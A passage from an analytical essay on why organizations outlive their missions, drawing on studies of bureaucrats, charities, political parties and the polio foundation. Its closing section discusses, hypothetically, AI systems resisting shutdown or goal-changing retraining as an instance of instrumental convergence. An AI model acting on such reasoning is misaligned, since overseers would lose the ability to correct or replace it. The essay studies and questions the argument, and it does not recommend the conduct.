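Niskanen had senior officials in mind, and an average over all employees might hide what happens to them. But in *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy* (1994), Johnson and Libecap found an even weaker link among senior administrative and professional staff, with a doubling in agency size associated with about 3.3 per cent more pay. Salaries were also about 1 per cent higher in agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees than in those with more than 100,000.

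Civil service rules limit how much the pay of US federal employees depends on their agency's growth. White-collar staff are on a national pay scale, which Congress usually raises by the same percentage for everyone. Promotion depends so heavily on seniority that many people advance whether or not their agency grows. Outsiders can enter at almost any grade, so a senior post created by growth may go to a newcomer. The model of Parkinson's law assumes that it goes to someone already in the agency. Congress also caps the pay of senior career officials and fixes how many people each agency may employ.

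Johnson and Libecap suggest that Congress weakened the link between an agency's size and its officials' pay as an alternative to watching every agency more closely. If so, the weak link doesn't show that officials would refuse to expand their agencies for money, since legislators may have removed the reward because they expected officials to pursue it.

The figures compare similar employees in two years and do not follow individual careers. The period was also unusual, since the Reagan administration was building up defense and cutting many domestic agencies. Salary records also don't show whether an official who ran an expansion gained a better reputation or a better offer from a private firm. But Johnson and Libecap cite a 1991 study by Robert Young as further evidence that officials who enlarge their staff gain few direct benefits.

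Federal employees also had other ways to gain higher pay. Between 1949 and 1990, state and local governments increased their workforce by 292 per cent and the federal government by only 63 per cent, yet average federal pay stayed between 22 and 39 per cent higher than state and local pay. Johnson and Libecap attribute much of this advantage to unions, which lobbied for favorable rules and gave more campaign money to members of the congressional committees that dealt with the civil service. Supervisors also moved jobs into higher grades than the work justified. Between 1980 and 1985 this added about 3 per cent to the typical salary, beyond the raises Congress had authorized. That is not far below the highest estimate of the salary gain from doubling an agency, and it did not require a larger budget from Congress. Here, staff self-interest made government more expensive without making any agency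 larger.

Johnson and Libecap also found that federal employees were no more likely to vote than similar people in private jobs, though they would have an extra reason to vote if they earned more when government grew. State and local employees were more likely to vote, and they had less job protection if an election went badly. Merit rules covered over 92 per cent of federal employees in 1970, and by one estimate from the 1980s only about 65 per cent of state and local employees. The difference suggests that people act when their jobs are at risk, though a single vote is a weak measure of effort.

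### Secure jobs and resistance to closure

Rules that protect officials' pay and jobs reduce what they would lose if their agency closed, so on the staff-interest account such rules should weaken resistance to closure. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines' fares and routes, closed on 1 January 1985 as part of deregulation. According to Johnson and Libecap, its career officials put up no sustained resistance. The staff had shrunk from 734 in 1980 to 367 in 1984 as people left, and most of the remaining employees moved with their work to the Department of Transportation.

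The officials let the board go easily, as one would expect of people with little to lose. But officials who cared only about air travel might have done the same, because Congress had decided that most of the board's work was no longer worth doing, and another department took over the rest.

Career officials at the Environmental Protection Agency had about as much job security as those at the aeronautics board, but when the Reagan administration tried to slow the enforcement of environmental rules, they resisted and went on enforcing them. Job security alone therefore can't explain why one group fought and the other didn't. Johnson and Libecap point to the environmental officials' professional commitment. Although civil service rules remove much of the financial reason to fight, they also make it safer for officials to fight for other reasons.

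The US Forest Service is closer to the example of the charity offered funding on the condition that it run a museum. In the 1960s, selling more timber increased the service's budget and fitted its foresters' idea of their mission, so either self-interest or the mission could explain its growth. Later, the budget and the mission conflicted. The Department of Agriculture, which includes the service, employed 121 wildlife biologists in 1972 and 1,159 in 1991, and some senior officials became willing to give up budget, and even their jobs, to avoid more logging. John Mumma, the first wildlife biologist to become a regional forester, resisted demands to cut more timber in fifteen national forests, and his superiors asked him to resign.

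Officials who turn down money like this are hard to describe as budget maximizers. But Mumma held the values of a newer profession within the service and wasn't defending its older purpose, which was largely to supply the timber and grazing industries. His case is good evidence that officials act on their beliefs about the work, and weaker evidence that those beliefs keep an organization to its original mission.

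### What officials say they want

An official who expects no raise may still want her agency to grow, so researchers have asked officials directly about the spending they want. In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), the political scientist Julie Dolan compared the spending preferences of the general public with those of the Senior Executive Service, whose members are among the federal government's top managers. The executives wanted less spending than the public did in most categories. Dolan did the research in 1996 and 1997 and covered 15 programs, according to Government Executive (2002), a magazine for federal managers. About 47 per cent of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, the federal pension program, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the executives.

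The executives did not favor their own agencies either. Career officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled, and they thought public schools were more deserving of an increase.

The comparison with the public is not very informative about self-interest. Senior executives earn more than most people and know more about what programs cost, so they may prefer lower spending for reasons unrelated to their jobs. The health officials' preference for schools is more informative, because the same people are judging programs inside and outside their department. But spending on a program is different from the budget of the office that runs it. Most Social Security money goes to pensioners, and a 10 per cent increase in pensions would require hardly any more staff.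 An executive could oppose the increase and still want twenty more people in her own office. Dunleavy's officials, who care about their own unit but little about money it passes on to others, might well answer as these executives did.

State agency heads have answered questions about growth for much longer. The political scientist Deil Wright started a series of surveys in the 1960s that later ran twice a decade until 2008 (Palus and Yackee, 2017, *Partisan Alignment and Delegation to the U.S. Bureaucracy*). Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004) used answers from 1964 to 1998 to place agency heads on a continuum from budget minimizers to budget maximizers, and argued that it is inaccurate to call all officials maximizers. Their view is closer to that of Downs, who expected only some types of official to want growth, than to Niskanen's.

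A survey of Michigan voters that Johnson and Libecap describe shows some signs of self-interest. State employees, like other voters, wanted the state to spend less. But state and local employees wanted local government to spend slightly more, while people with private jobs wanted it to spend less.

Officials may also give researchers the answer that sounds responsible. In the mid-1990s, when the Clinton administration was promising a smaller and more efficient government, an executive might have been reluctant to say that her agency should grow. Formal budget requests, by contrast, can overstate what an agency needs. If a director needs $900,000 and expects the ministry to cut every request by a tenth, she will ask for $1 million.

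A director may sincerely want a larger budget out of self-interest or because the mission needs it. To help distinguish these motives, it would be more useful to ask whether she would still want the money spent if another agency received it and did the same work equally well. A director who cared only about the mission should say yes.

Overstaffing isn't proof of self-interest either. *Time Consistency and Bureaucratic Budget Competition* models officials who care only about their division's output, compete for budgets and can't easily dismiss anyone. They hire more people than they can use because the sponsor will later want to give those people the equipment to be productive. The director of the parasite charity might hire ten permanent field workers before she has vehicles for them, knowing that the ministry will prefer buying vehicles to paying ten people to sit in an office. An auditor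 who visited before the vehicles arrived would report slack. So slack, which distinguished devoted directors from comfortable ones in the simpler models, can fail to do so when directors plan ahead.

### The evidence from government spending

Other economists examined government spending for evidence that officials maximize their budgets. *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991) describes Thomas Borcherding's estimate that growing public demand, measured through income, wealth and population, explained only about half of the growth of the public sector. Borcherding's variables left the other half unexplained, which doesn't show that officials caused it. Pensioners who lobby for higher pensions could have caused some of it.

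McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, tested a more specific prediction. In Niskanen's model, an agency's budget can rise when its work becomes cheaper. The budget-maximizing director in the earlier example monitored 40 villages for $2.4 million. If a cheaper test cuts the cost by $10,000 per village, those 40 cost $2 million. She can then add five more villages, which cost more than the average because they are harder to reach. Her budget rises to $2.475 million, which is what all 45 are worth to the ministry. Economists call demand "elastic" when a lower price raises total spending. If Niskanen is right, demand for public services should look elastic, but McGuire found that existing research on government did not support this. A second prediction, about how agencies' demand for labor responds to wages, also lacked support.

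This result is evidence against Niskanen's model as a whole, but less clearly against the motive it assumes directors have. If the sponsor bargains harder than Niskanen supposed, the model's predictions can fail even if the director is as ambitious as he thought.

*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*, edited by Blais and Dion (1991), assesses the theory that officials try to maximize their budgets, with chapters on how officials vote, what they believe, what their unions achieve and whether the theory applies in Europe. In the chapter on voting, public employees in the United States leaned only modestly towards the Democrats, whom the researchers treated as the party of larger government. Johnson and Libecap summarize the book as finding only limited support for budget maximization, partly because officials have little to gain personally from a larger budget.

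Niskanen himself proposed in 1991 that the theory should assume officials maximize slack instead of the total budget. This change makes the theory much less able to explain growth, because a director who wants only slack has no reason to expand beyond the efficient size.

### What fundraising can show about a charity's aims

Charities that depend on donors have to decide how much to spend on fundraising. In *The Revealed Objective Functions of Nonprofit Firms* (1986), the economist Richard Steinberg inferred these charities' goals from this decision by estimating how much the next dollar spent on fundraising would bring in.

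Suppose the parasite charity loses its grant and turns to the public. If it spends F thousand dollars on fundraising, it receives D = 5F − 0.02F² thousand dollars in donations. It writes to the most generous people first, so each further dollar spent brings in less than the last. The next dollar spent brings in 5 − 0.04F dollars.

A charity that wants as much money as possible for its services, which Steinberg calls a service maximizer, stops fundraising when another dollar spent brings in only one dollar. This happens when it spends $100,000 (F = 100), which raises $300,000 and leaves $200,000 for monitoring. A budget maximizer wants the largest total, so it continues until another dollar brings in nothing, at $125,000 (F = 125). It raises $312,500 but has only $187,500 left for monitoring, because the last $25,000 it spent on fundraising brought in $12,500.

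Average returns on fundraising can't distinguish a service maximizer from a budget maximizer. ArtsJournal's *Efficiency in fund raising* (2014) discusses a finding that the average arts organization received nearly $8 for each dollar it spent on fundraising. It explains that this doesn't show the organization should spend more, because the next fundraiser it hires might bring in less than her salary. In the example, the service maximizer receives an average of $3 per dollar spent and the budget maximizer $2.50, so an outsider who saw only those averages might well encourage both to continue.

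Steinberg followed organizations over several years, using a statistical method that allowed the response to fundraising to differ between them. Organizations in welfare, education and the arts appeared to maximize services, while those in health appeared to maximize their budgets. He couldn't determine what research organizations were maximizing.

The name "service maximizer" is slightly misleading, because fundraising costs show only that a charity wants as much as possible left over after paying them. A director who plans to spend the 200 left over on test kits would stop at F = 100, and so would a director who plans to spend half of it on a nicer office. The difference between welfare and health charities therefore does not establish that the first are devoted and the second self-interested. To tell these motives apart, one would have to look at what the charities buy.

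The health result is harder to reconcile with the mission, since a charity that spends a dollar to raise less than a dollar seems to be spending money just to get bigger. But such fundraising may still serve the mission. A new donor who gives $40 this year may give $40 a year for a decade, so a letter that loses money now can pay for itself several times over. A fundraising letter may also describe the early symptoms of a disease, and so do part of the charity's work. A health charity could therefore look like a budget maximizer even if its managers cared only about patients.

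### When one charity's gain is another's loss

The test also counts every dollar a charity receives as new money for the cause. Suppose half of what the parasite charity raises would otherwise have gone to a second charity that does the same work equally well. Each dollar it receives then adds only 50 cents to the fight against the parasite, so a director who cared about the mission would stop at F = 75, where another dollar of fundraising brings in $2.

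| The director wants | Fundraising (F) | Donations (D) | Left for the charity | Net gain to the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most for the cause | 75 | 262.5 | 187.5 | 56.25 |
| The most for the charity's services | 100 | 300 | 200 | 50 |
| The largest budget | 125 | 312.5 | 187.5 | 31.25 |

The last column is half of the donations minus the cost of raising them. A charity that Steinberg's method would classify as a service maximizer therefore does slightly more fundraising than its own mission justifies. A director who valued her charity's work above the same work done elsewhere would make the same choice. She may not earn more by doing so, and may not notice that she is doing it.

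Lowry (1997), in *The Private Production of Public Goods*, studied 16 environmental groups whose managers could choose between raising money and pursuing the cause. The groups offered members private benefits, which might include a magazine, and also worked for public goods like clean air, which people enjoy whether or not they pay. Lowry found that spending on public goods had no effect on income from members' dues, and that the groups paid for it out of their other activities. Managers who only wanted more income from dues would have had no reason to do this. They may have needed results to show other funders, but the pattern is easier to explain if they cared about the environment. Some of the groups' spending on information may have both raised money and advanced the cause, like the health charities' letters.

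A charity may also have a goal other than maximizing its services or its budget. In Steinberg's framework, a government grant should leave fundraising unchanged, because it doesn't alter how much the next dollar spent on fundraising raises. But the economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne found in 2003 that American arts and social service organizations reduced their fundraising after they received government grants. The organizations may have had enough money for the work they had planned, or their staff may dislike asking for it. Donors may also give less in response to fundraising once they know that the government is paying, in which case even a charity trying to maximize its services would do less fundraising.

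Quality is another possible aim. An orchestra can play popular pieces to full halls or difficult ones to smaller audiences, and *Managerial Objectives of Symphony Orchestras* tries to infer how managers weigh attendance against quality. It makes separate estimates for three classes of orchestra, because orchestras with different budgets may have different goals.

*What Do Nonprofit Organizations Seek?*, which builds on Steinberg's method, casts doubt on all such inferences. A charity's aims result from the preferences of its executives, board, funders and regulators, and if these conflict, the charity may have no coherent objective. At the parasite charity, the head of fundraising might want a record total, while the treasurer might want the most money for test kits. If they compromise on a fundraising budget of $112,500, the last dollar spent raises only 50 cents, and from that a researcher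 would infer an aim that neither of them has.

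## Case histories: paid officials, volunteers and completed missions

Case histories can show which people in an organization wanted it to continue, while budgets and fundraising returns show only what the organization did. Some cover organizations that had completed their mission or paid almost nobody. The most famous case, Germany's Social Democratic Party before the First World War, had thousands of paid officials and was far from completing its mission.

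### Michels and the German Social Democrats

Robert Michels published *Political Parties* in German in 1911. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, and he wanted to explain why a few cautious officials controlled a party that stood for democracy and revolution. According to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy*, he had been an active member from 1902 to 1907, and the party was the first socialist party in the world with a million members.

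Michels's explanation starts with the needs of the mission. In the excerpts published as *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970), he argues that a single worker is defenseless against an employer, so workers have to organize, and their strength grows with their numbers. But ten thousand people can't meet every time a decision is due, so they appoint delegates. At first they control these delegates tightly. Leagues of Italian farm workers required four-fifths of the vote to elect a leader, and he couldn't negotiate over wages until every member had signed his written authority.

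As the work becomes more complicated, delegates need to know about law, accounts and public speaking. The German party's early local agents kept their ordinary jobs and received little or no pay, but full-time professionals mostly replaced them. In 1906 the party opened a school in Berlin to train officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 found posts in it right after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labor. Michels noticed that students who failed to get a post tended to be discontented with the party.

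An official who got a paid post soon depended on it. Michels wrote that former manual workers lost the aptitude for their old trade, so losing their position would be a financial disaster. Their staff rent (what they stood to lose by leaving) grew with every year in office. They also became hard to remove, because nobody else knew the work. In 1906, 24 of the 27 Italian socialist deputies resigned in a dispute with ordinary party members over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

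Michels's "iron law of oligarchy" is about who controls a party. His argument about survival comes near the end of *Political Parties*, in the chapter that the 1966 edition lists as "The Conservative Basis of Organization". There he writes that organization turns from a means into an end. A party with many members, a full treasury and its own newspapers has a lot to lose in a fight with the government, so it avoids one. He gives its officials two motives for this caution. One is identification, because they love what they have built as an artist loves a work that took great labor. The other is staff self-interest, because thousands of them fear for their livelihoods if the government dissolves the party.

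Michels therefore used both accounts. He didn't think pay was the main cause of oligarchy, which he attributed partly to changes in the leaders' psychology but "still more" to the tactical and technical needs of any disciplined organization. Later sociologists combined his ideas with Weber's. Kleidman (1994) describes the resulting "Weber-Michels model", in which leaders choose a cautious course both to keep the organization alive and to improve their own careers.

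Caution could also have served the mission. German law had banned the party's associations and newspapers from 1878 to 1890, so its officials had good reason to fear another ban. In the summer of 1914, as war approached, the leaders sent two members of the executive to Zurich with party funds. Leaders who expected a ban would have protected the funds whether they cared about salaries or about socialism. A few days later, the party's deputies voted for war loans. They also feared a Russian invasion, and many of their voters supported the war. Michels added a chapter on party life in wartime to the English edition, *Political parties* (1915).

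Critics object that Michels built a law on one extreme case. He thought Germans were unusually willing to obey, and that conservative tendencies had gone further in the German party than in any other socialist party. The Jacobin article calls the law seriously flawed, though it accepts that professional officials tend to take over large parties. Garner and Zald (2012), in *Reflections on a Theory of the Transformation of Social Movement Organizations*, recall a 1963 seminar that discussed the model's limits and the many other ways such organizations can change. Some become more radical, for instance, and others merge or disappear.

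Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described a counterexample in *Union Democracy* (1956). In the American printers' union, two internal parties competed for office, and members regularly voted leaders out. One reason was that printers had nearly the same pay and standing as union officers, so a defeated officer could return to his trade without much loss. A defender of Michels can reply that this exception supports his reasoning about livelihoods, since leaders who gained little from office held on to it less tightly. But these officers were giving up only their own posts in a union that would continue without them, so their behavior doesn't tell us whether they would have let the union close.

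### How a means becomes an end

The American sociologist Robert Merton made the idea of goal displacement well known in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), which explains how officials come to value rules that were originally only a means to an end. An organization needs its officials to follow rules reliably, so it encourages them to feel strongly about doing so and rewards the careful ones with promotion and a pension. Officials then become attached to the rules themselves and apply them even where doing so defeats the rules' purpose.

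Merton's example of goal displacement is the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. The US Department of Labor ruled that Balchen couldn't become a citizen because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted his five years' residence. Career rewards may have helped to make the officials rigid, but nobody's job depended on the ruling, and the officials were not trying to enlarge or save their department. Goal displacement can therefore occur even when members are not protecting their income or their organization.

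In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills distinguished this gradual drift from what he called a succession of goals, in which an organization openly adopts a new purpose because it has achieved the old one or the old one no longer matters. Succession requires a decision, unlike drift, which can happen without anyone noticing, so a researcher can ask who made the decision and what they wanted.

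### The polio foundation after the vaccine

Sills studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. Its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, asked Americans to send dimes to the White House, and the foundation later took the campaign's name. The foundation paid for research while its volunteers helped patients. It funded the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine, which researchers tested on more than 1.8 million children, as National Geographic (2015) recounts. On 12 April 1955 the head of the trial declared the vaccine "safe, effective and potent", and vaccinations began within days.

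The announcement ended the search for a vaccine, but most children still needed vaccinating and thousands of patients still needed care. The mission-based account could easily justify a few more years of that work. By 1957, however, American polio cases had fallen to fewer than 6,000, from about 58,000 in 1952. The next year the foundation took on birth defects and arthritis. A photograph from East Carolina University, reproduced by VCU Libraries, shows a man raising money to fight "birth defects, arthritis, and polio".

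The foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, had been thinking about a new purpose since the day of the victory. A speaker in an oral history at Columbia University recalls that when reporters asked O'Connor on 12 April what the foundation would do next, he called mental health the country's greatest single problem and said the foundation was considering it. The speaker regrets that O'Connor chose arthritis and birth defects instead, and doesn't know why he did.

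Mental illness, arthritis and birth defects have little in common with each other or with polio. O'Connor considered all three, which suggests that he had decided the foundation should continue before he decided what it should do. The original mission can't explain this, since it gave no reason to prefer any of the three.

The foundation's abilities better justify keeping it open. O'Connor had run its fundraising since the annual balls on Roosevelt's birthday in the 1930s. Dartmouth Medicine's *The Man in the Middle* compares that effort to a political campaign, with buttons, banners and local postmasters as honorary chairmen. By 1955 the foundation had volunteers across the country and close relations with medical researchers, both of which would have been hard to rebuild if it had closed. Like Weber's apparatus, this network could serve a new mission as well as the old one.

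The foundation also left part of its old mission unfinished, if that mission was to end polio everywhere. The disease went on paralyzing children abroad, and in the 1980s Rotary International, a federation of service clubs, became a leader of the campaign to eradicate it. People devoted purely to ending polio might have taken the vaccine overseas in 1958, though O'Connor could have answered that Roosevelt had founded a national organization for Americans.

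If the foundation had closed, employees at headquarters and its paid representatives in the states would have lost their salaries. O'Connor had a law practice, and accounts of the polio years usually describe him as an unpaid president, so he had mainly his position to lose. The volunteers in the local chapters had no income at stake. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* raises a question from Sills's book about what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once their job is done.

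Sills found that some volunteers had had polio themselves or had nursed a sick child. Others thought that good citizens should help, or liked joining things, and many had come because a friend asked them. Many also thought that an organization that had done so well against polio should take on another disease. Because they were unpaid, pay can't explain that support. It is consistent with identification with the foundation and, for some volunteers, probably the pleasure of working with friends.

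By a strict standard, the foundation contradicts the mission-based account, which predicts that an organization will close once it has achieved its purpose. But this doesn't show that salaries kept the foundation going. National headquarters controlled its program, so the volunteers' attitude shows only that they were willing to follow its leaders into new work. We don't know whether the chapters would have kept the foundation alive if headquarters had wanted to close it. Sills published his book before the mission changed, and his research began as a study that the foundation commissioned. A stronger test would have followed the chapters after 1958 and compared those with paid help to those without it.

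### Causes that paid few of their members

The members of the American Anti-Slavery Society who wanted it to continue were those with the least to lose financially if it closed. In May 1865, with slavery about to end, its president, William Lloyd Garrison, proposed dissolving it. He had earned his living for more than thirty years from an abolitionist newspaper, *The Liberator*, which he closed at the end of that year. The members rejected his proposal by 118 votes to 48. Wendell Phillips, who led the opposition and replaced him as president, had inherited wealth.

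Garrison thought that abolishing slavery completed the society's mission, but Phillips thought that freed people would not be secure until they could vote. The society closed in 1870, soon after the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited states from denying the vote because of race. Self-interest explains very little of this, since the members had argued for continuing because the mission was unfinished, and they closed the society once they had what they had asked for.

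The Woman's Christian Temperance Union campaigned for a ban on alcohol, which the United States adopted in 1920 and repealed in 1933. The union continued after this defeat, although most of the women who ran its local branches were unpaid. In *Social Structure and Moral Reform* (1955), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield traced the occupations of local officers' husbands from 1885 to 1950 and found that the leaders increasingly came from less prosperous families. Drinking had become respectable among the middle class, so campaigning against it no longer brought a woman much standing there.

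The union could have tried to win back prosperous women by advocating moderation. It kept to total abstinence, roughly as a board devoted to its mission would turn down a donor's money for a museum. The women who disagreed may simply have left, so the remaining members were those who cared most about abstinence. In *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), Gusfield argued that temperance also let a declining social group defend the standing of its way of life. If so, status replaced income as a motive, but that status depended on keeping the original goal.

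The movement for the Townsend Plan, by contrast, lost most of its members. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a California doctor, began campaigning for a government pension for older Americans. His plan soon promised $200 a month to people over sixty, who would have to spend it within the month. According to History News Network, his organization had two kinds of leader in Townsend, who led the movement, and Robert Clements, a real estate broker who earned commissions from it. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, with much smaller pensions. Membership fell from more than two million at its height to below 60,000 by 1951.

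In a 1955 article, Sheldon Messinger examined how the organization adapted to this decline. Its leaders sold vitamins and other products to members, and the local clubs held more card parties and other social events. Messinger concluded that leaders and members had come to care more about keeping the organization going than about the pension plan. This is a much clearer case of goal displacement than the temperance union.

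The motive is harder to establish. Clements left in 1936, during a congressional investigation of the organization's finances, and the organization lasted many years without him, so his commissions can't explain its later survival. The remaining leaders still got money from dues and sales. Most members got none, and for an elderly person the company at a weekly card party may have been reason enough to pay dues. Friendship can therefore keep a club meeting without any salaries, but it gives members little reason to care about the club's purpose, so leaders who do earn money can more easily drop the original goal.

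### Paid staff in the pro-choice movement

Comparing these organizations is difficult because they differ in much more than pay. Suzanne Staggenborg made a closer comparison in *The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1988), which studied 13 American organizations, national and local, that worked for the same cause. Some had paid leaders, written procedures and a fixed division of work, while others relied on volunteers and informal arrangements. Volunteers had usually started the movement's organizations and devised new tactics, but the formal organizations were less likely than the informal ones to dissolve when public interest was low.

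The movement had won its main demand in 1973, when the Supreme Court established a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. In her later book *The Pro-Choice Movement*, Staggenborg attributes the movement's continued activity to professional leadership and formal structures, and to grassroots support and threats from opponents. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* similarly reports that mobilizing people was harder after the victory, but that opponents' attacks built the movement up again.

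The finding that organizations with paid staff last longer is weaker evidence of self-interest than it first appears. Paid staff may have wanted to keep their jobs, but they could also do the dull work that keeps an organization running, such as renewing memberships and filing accounts, in years when volunteers had lost interest. Even staff who would happily take another job do that work while they are paid for it. Reliable donors may also explain part of the link, because an organization that has them can afford staff and would probably have lasted longer anyway.

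The mission also turned out to be unfinished, because the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022. Anyone who argued in 1973 that the organizations should stay open in case the right to abortion was lost was correct, whether or not she was paid to work for them. The parasite charity's laboratory is the same sort of precaution, and an outsider who called it a pretext for keeping jobs could turn out to be wrong fifty years later.

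### Short contracts and committed staff

Financial pressure can affect aid workers who believe strongly in their work. Cooley and Ron (2002) argue in *The NGO Scramble* that insecurity and competition for contracts often lead aid organizations to act against their own ideals. Contracts in wartime relief usually lasted three to six months. An organization had to hire staff and rent offices at the start of a contract, and could recover these costs only by winning another. Donors also added a fixed percentage for overheads. At 8 per cent, for example, a $5 million contract would give headquarters $400,000 to spend as it liked.

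One of Cooley and Ron's cases is Goma, in what was then Zaire, where refugees from Rwanda gathered in 1994. Hutu fighters responsible for the Rwandan genocide lived in the camps, recruited there and sold some of the aid. Cooley and Ron drew on 35 discussions with staff of a respected relief organization that they call "Refugee Help". At the height of the crisis, overhead payments from Goma covered about 13 per cent of the organization's headquarters costs. Managers recalled constant questions from headquarters about contracts. One said that nobody had asked him to work on the ethical problem, though he had not been told to stop looking into it.

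Many of the staff were troubled by the fighters' presence, but they feared that the organization would lose its contracts if it protested publicly. Another relief group had signaled that it would take over immediately if Refugee Help even paused its distributions. The refugees would therefore have received food either way (in the earlier notation, r was close to 1), so feeding them gave Refugee Help little reason to keep that particular contract. But it had a wider reason to keep the contract, which paid for trucks, radios and trained staff that it could use in the next emergency. Keeping quiet therefore served both the organization's own interest and its long-term mission.

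The Belgian branch of Médecins Sans Frontières refused to bid for new contracts in Goma and campaigned against the fighters instead. Catholic Relief Services sometimes turned down government contracts that it thought were misguided. It could do this because Catholic dioceses also gave it money. These examples suggest that organizations can put the mission first more easily when they don't depend on the next contract.

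In Kyrgyzstan, Cooley and Ron found similar behavior among commercial consultants who advised the government on reform under one-year contracts. Among dozens of projects, they found only one that the contractors themselves had ended because the government wasn't cooperating. In Bosnia, local charities that had begun by helping people with psychological trauma accepted money for reconstruction when donors' priorities changed, though they had no special expertise in it.

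These cases don't show whether people were protecting the organization or their own jobs. Cooley and Ron assume that contractors are preoccupied with their organization's survival, but the end of a contract also threatens the employees. Robinson describes staff of South Sudanese aid organizations who live with short contracts, unpredictable salaries and pressure to stay employed. A donor could test the two motives separately by guaranteeing an organization's funding for ten years while keeping every employee on a six-month contract. If managers then began speaking openly about armed men in the camps, fear for the organization had probably kept them quiet before.

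### Why famous survivors can't give a rate

Researchers chose most of these cases because something interesting had happened in them. Michels wrote about a party he had belonged to. Sills compared the polio foundation with the Townsend organization, the temperance union, the YMCA and the American Red Cross, all of which had continued after their original goals were achieved, failed or lost importance. Cooley and Ron chose cases from three regions and three kinds of aid work, and they acknowledge that three cases aren't a definitive test. All three cases came from crowded fields, so Cooley and Ron couldn't compare them with places where one organization worked alone. Staggenborg's selection is more useful because it includes organizations that dissolved.

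Some organizations close voluntarily, but these cases attract less attention. The Anti-Corn Law League, which campaigned against British tariffs on imported grain, suspended itself in 1846, within about a week of winning. It revived in 1852, when a new government seemed likely to bring the tariffs back, and closed again once the danger passed. Thousands of smaller groups, such as committees formed to save a local library, probably disband after they win without anyone writing their history.

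To find out how often organizations outlive their missions, a researcher would have to list every organization in a field before its mission ended and then follow them all. Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo did something close to this in *Organizational Mortality in a Declining Social Movement* (1995), which examined the deaths of American peace organizations as the Cold War ended. But even there, it was debatable whether the mission had ended, because nuclear weapons remained.

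## The argument from organizations to AI systems without self-interested members

Some writers on AI safety treat the behavior of organizations as evidence of how AI systems will behave. For example, the essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* presents the US Department of Homeland Security as a case of instrumental convergence. According to the essay, the department began with the job of coordinating counterterrorism and came to control immigration enforcement, transport security and disaster response because wider authority makes almost any task easier. An advanced AI system with a difficult task, it argues, would seek wider authority for the same reason. This history is doubtful, since Congress gave the department most of those powers at the start by merging 22 existing agencies into it. The essay also doesn't discuss whether the officials had anything to gain.

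Such examples are used to argue that organizations with very different missions try to survive and grow because this helps their missions, so an AI system with a goal will do the same. Each part of this argument is questionable. Organizations that don't try to survive are more likely to disappear, so the remaining ones make this behavior look more universal than it is. Firms with chief executives near retirement are easier to buy, which suggests that organizations don't try to survive only for the sake of their missions. And an AI system may not pursue a lasting goal.

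If staff interests explain much of what organizations do, organizations are weak evidence about AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that pursuing a goal is enough to make a system resist closure. She would expect 90 per cent of organizations to resist if goals are enough, and 80 per cent if they aren't, because staff want to keep their jobs. By Bayes's rule, seeing one organization resist should raise her confidence that goals are enough only from 50 to 53 per cent. Now suppose nobody in the organization had a private stake in it, and she would expect 90 per cent of such organizations to resist if goals are enough but only 20 per cent if they aren't. The same observation should then raise her confidence to 82 per cent. Many observations of ordinary organizations could add up to stronger evidence only if she knew the 90 and 80 per cent figures for them precisely, which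 nobody does.

Even if organizations resist closure because their members want to keep their jobs, AI systems whose agents have no jobs to keep could still resist for other reasons. Similarly, if faulty wiring caused every fire in a town last year, a house without wiring could still burn down after a lightning strike. If the woman in the example learned that fear for jobs explained all the resistance she had seen, her confidence should return to about 50 per cent, where it started, rather than fall to zero.

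Organizations that gave up an unfinished mission when nobody's income was at stake could be evidence against the drive. Staggenborg's study of the pro-choice movement comes close to providing such evidence. It found that the informal groups, which relied on volunteers, were more likely to dissolve when public interest was low. But volunteers get tired and have families to look after, so their groups may have closed for reasons that wouldn't apply to AI agents.

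Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* summarizes the direct argument that survival helps with almost any goal, which doesn't mention organizations. Gallow and Thorstad dispute how much follows from that claim, but their objections don't depend on whether employees are self-interested.

The direct argument also has conditions. For AI, the most important is often whether something else would do the work equally well. A developer can replace an AI system with a copy or a newer model. If the replacement would pursue the same goal equally well, r is 1 and the goal gives the old system no reason to resist. If the replacement would have a different goal, r may be close to 0. A system that cared only about its goal might therefore accept deletion if its replacement would pursue that goal equally well, but resist retraining that would change the goal.

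In *Complex systems are hard to control*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt makes a broader argument about complex adaptive systems, which consist of many interacting parts that adapt over time. He includes firms, political parties, ecosystems and neural networks in this class. He argues that such systems often pursue goals that can't be derived from their official aims or their members' wishes, and that self-preservation and growth are common examples. If he is right, AI agents' lack of salaries makes little difference to whether systems of them try to survive and grow.

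Steinhardt names evolution as the reason living things preserve themselves and expand. For organizations, he mostly relies on the observation that they do the same, so he has not met Elster's demand for a mechanism. He considers the objection that a firm consists of people, who are agents, while a neural network consists of neurons, which are not. He replies that groups of neurons might form something like agents, and compares this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people find reasons to keep up a compulsion and sometimes resist treating it. This is an analogy, and he acknowledged in 2023 that such goals were not yet common in neural networks. But the objection has little force against an AI organization (several AI agents with different roles and a common goal), because its parts are already agents.

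### How members hold an organization back

Members' private interests can give an organization a reason to fight for survival, but they can also give it a reason to stop. Some companies lose to competitors because their executives would rather not work harder. Employees may defend a firm for years and still refuse to break the law for it.

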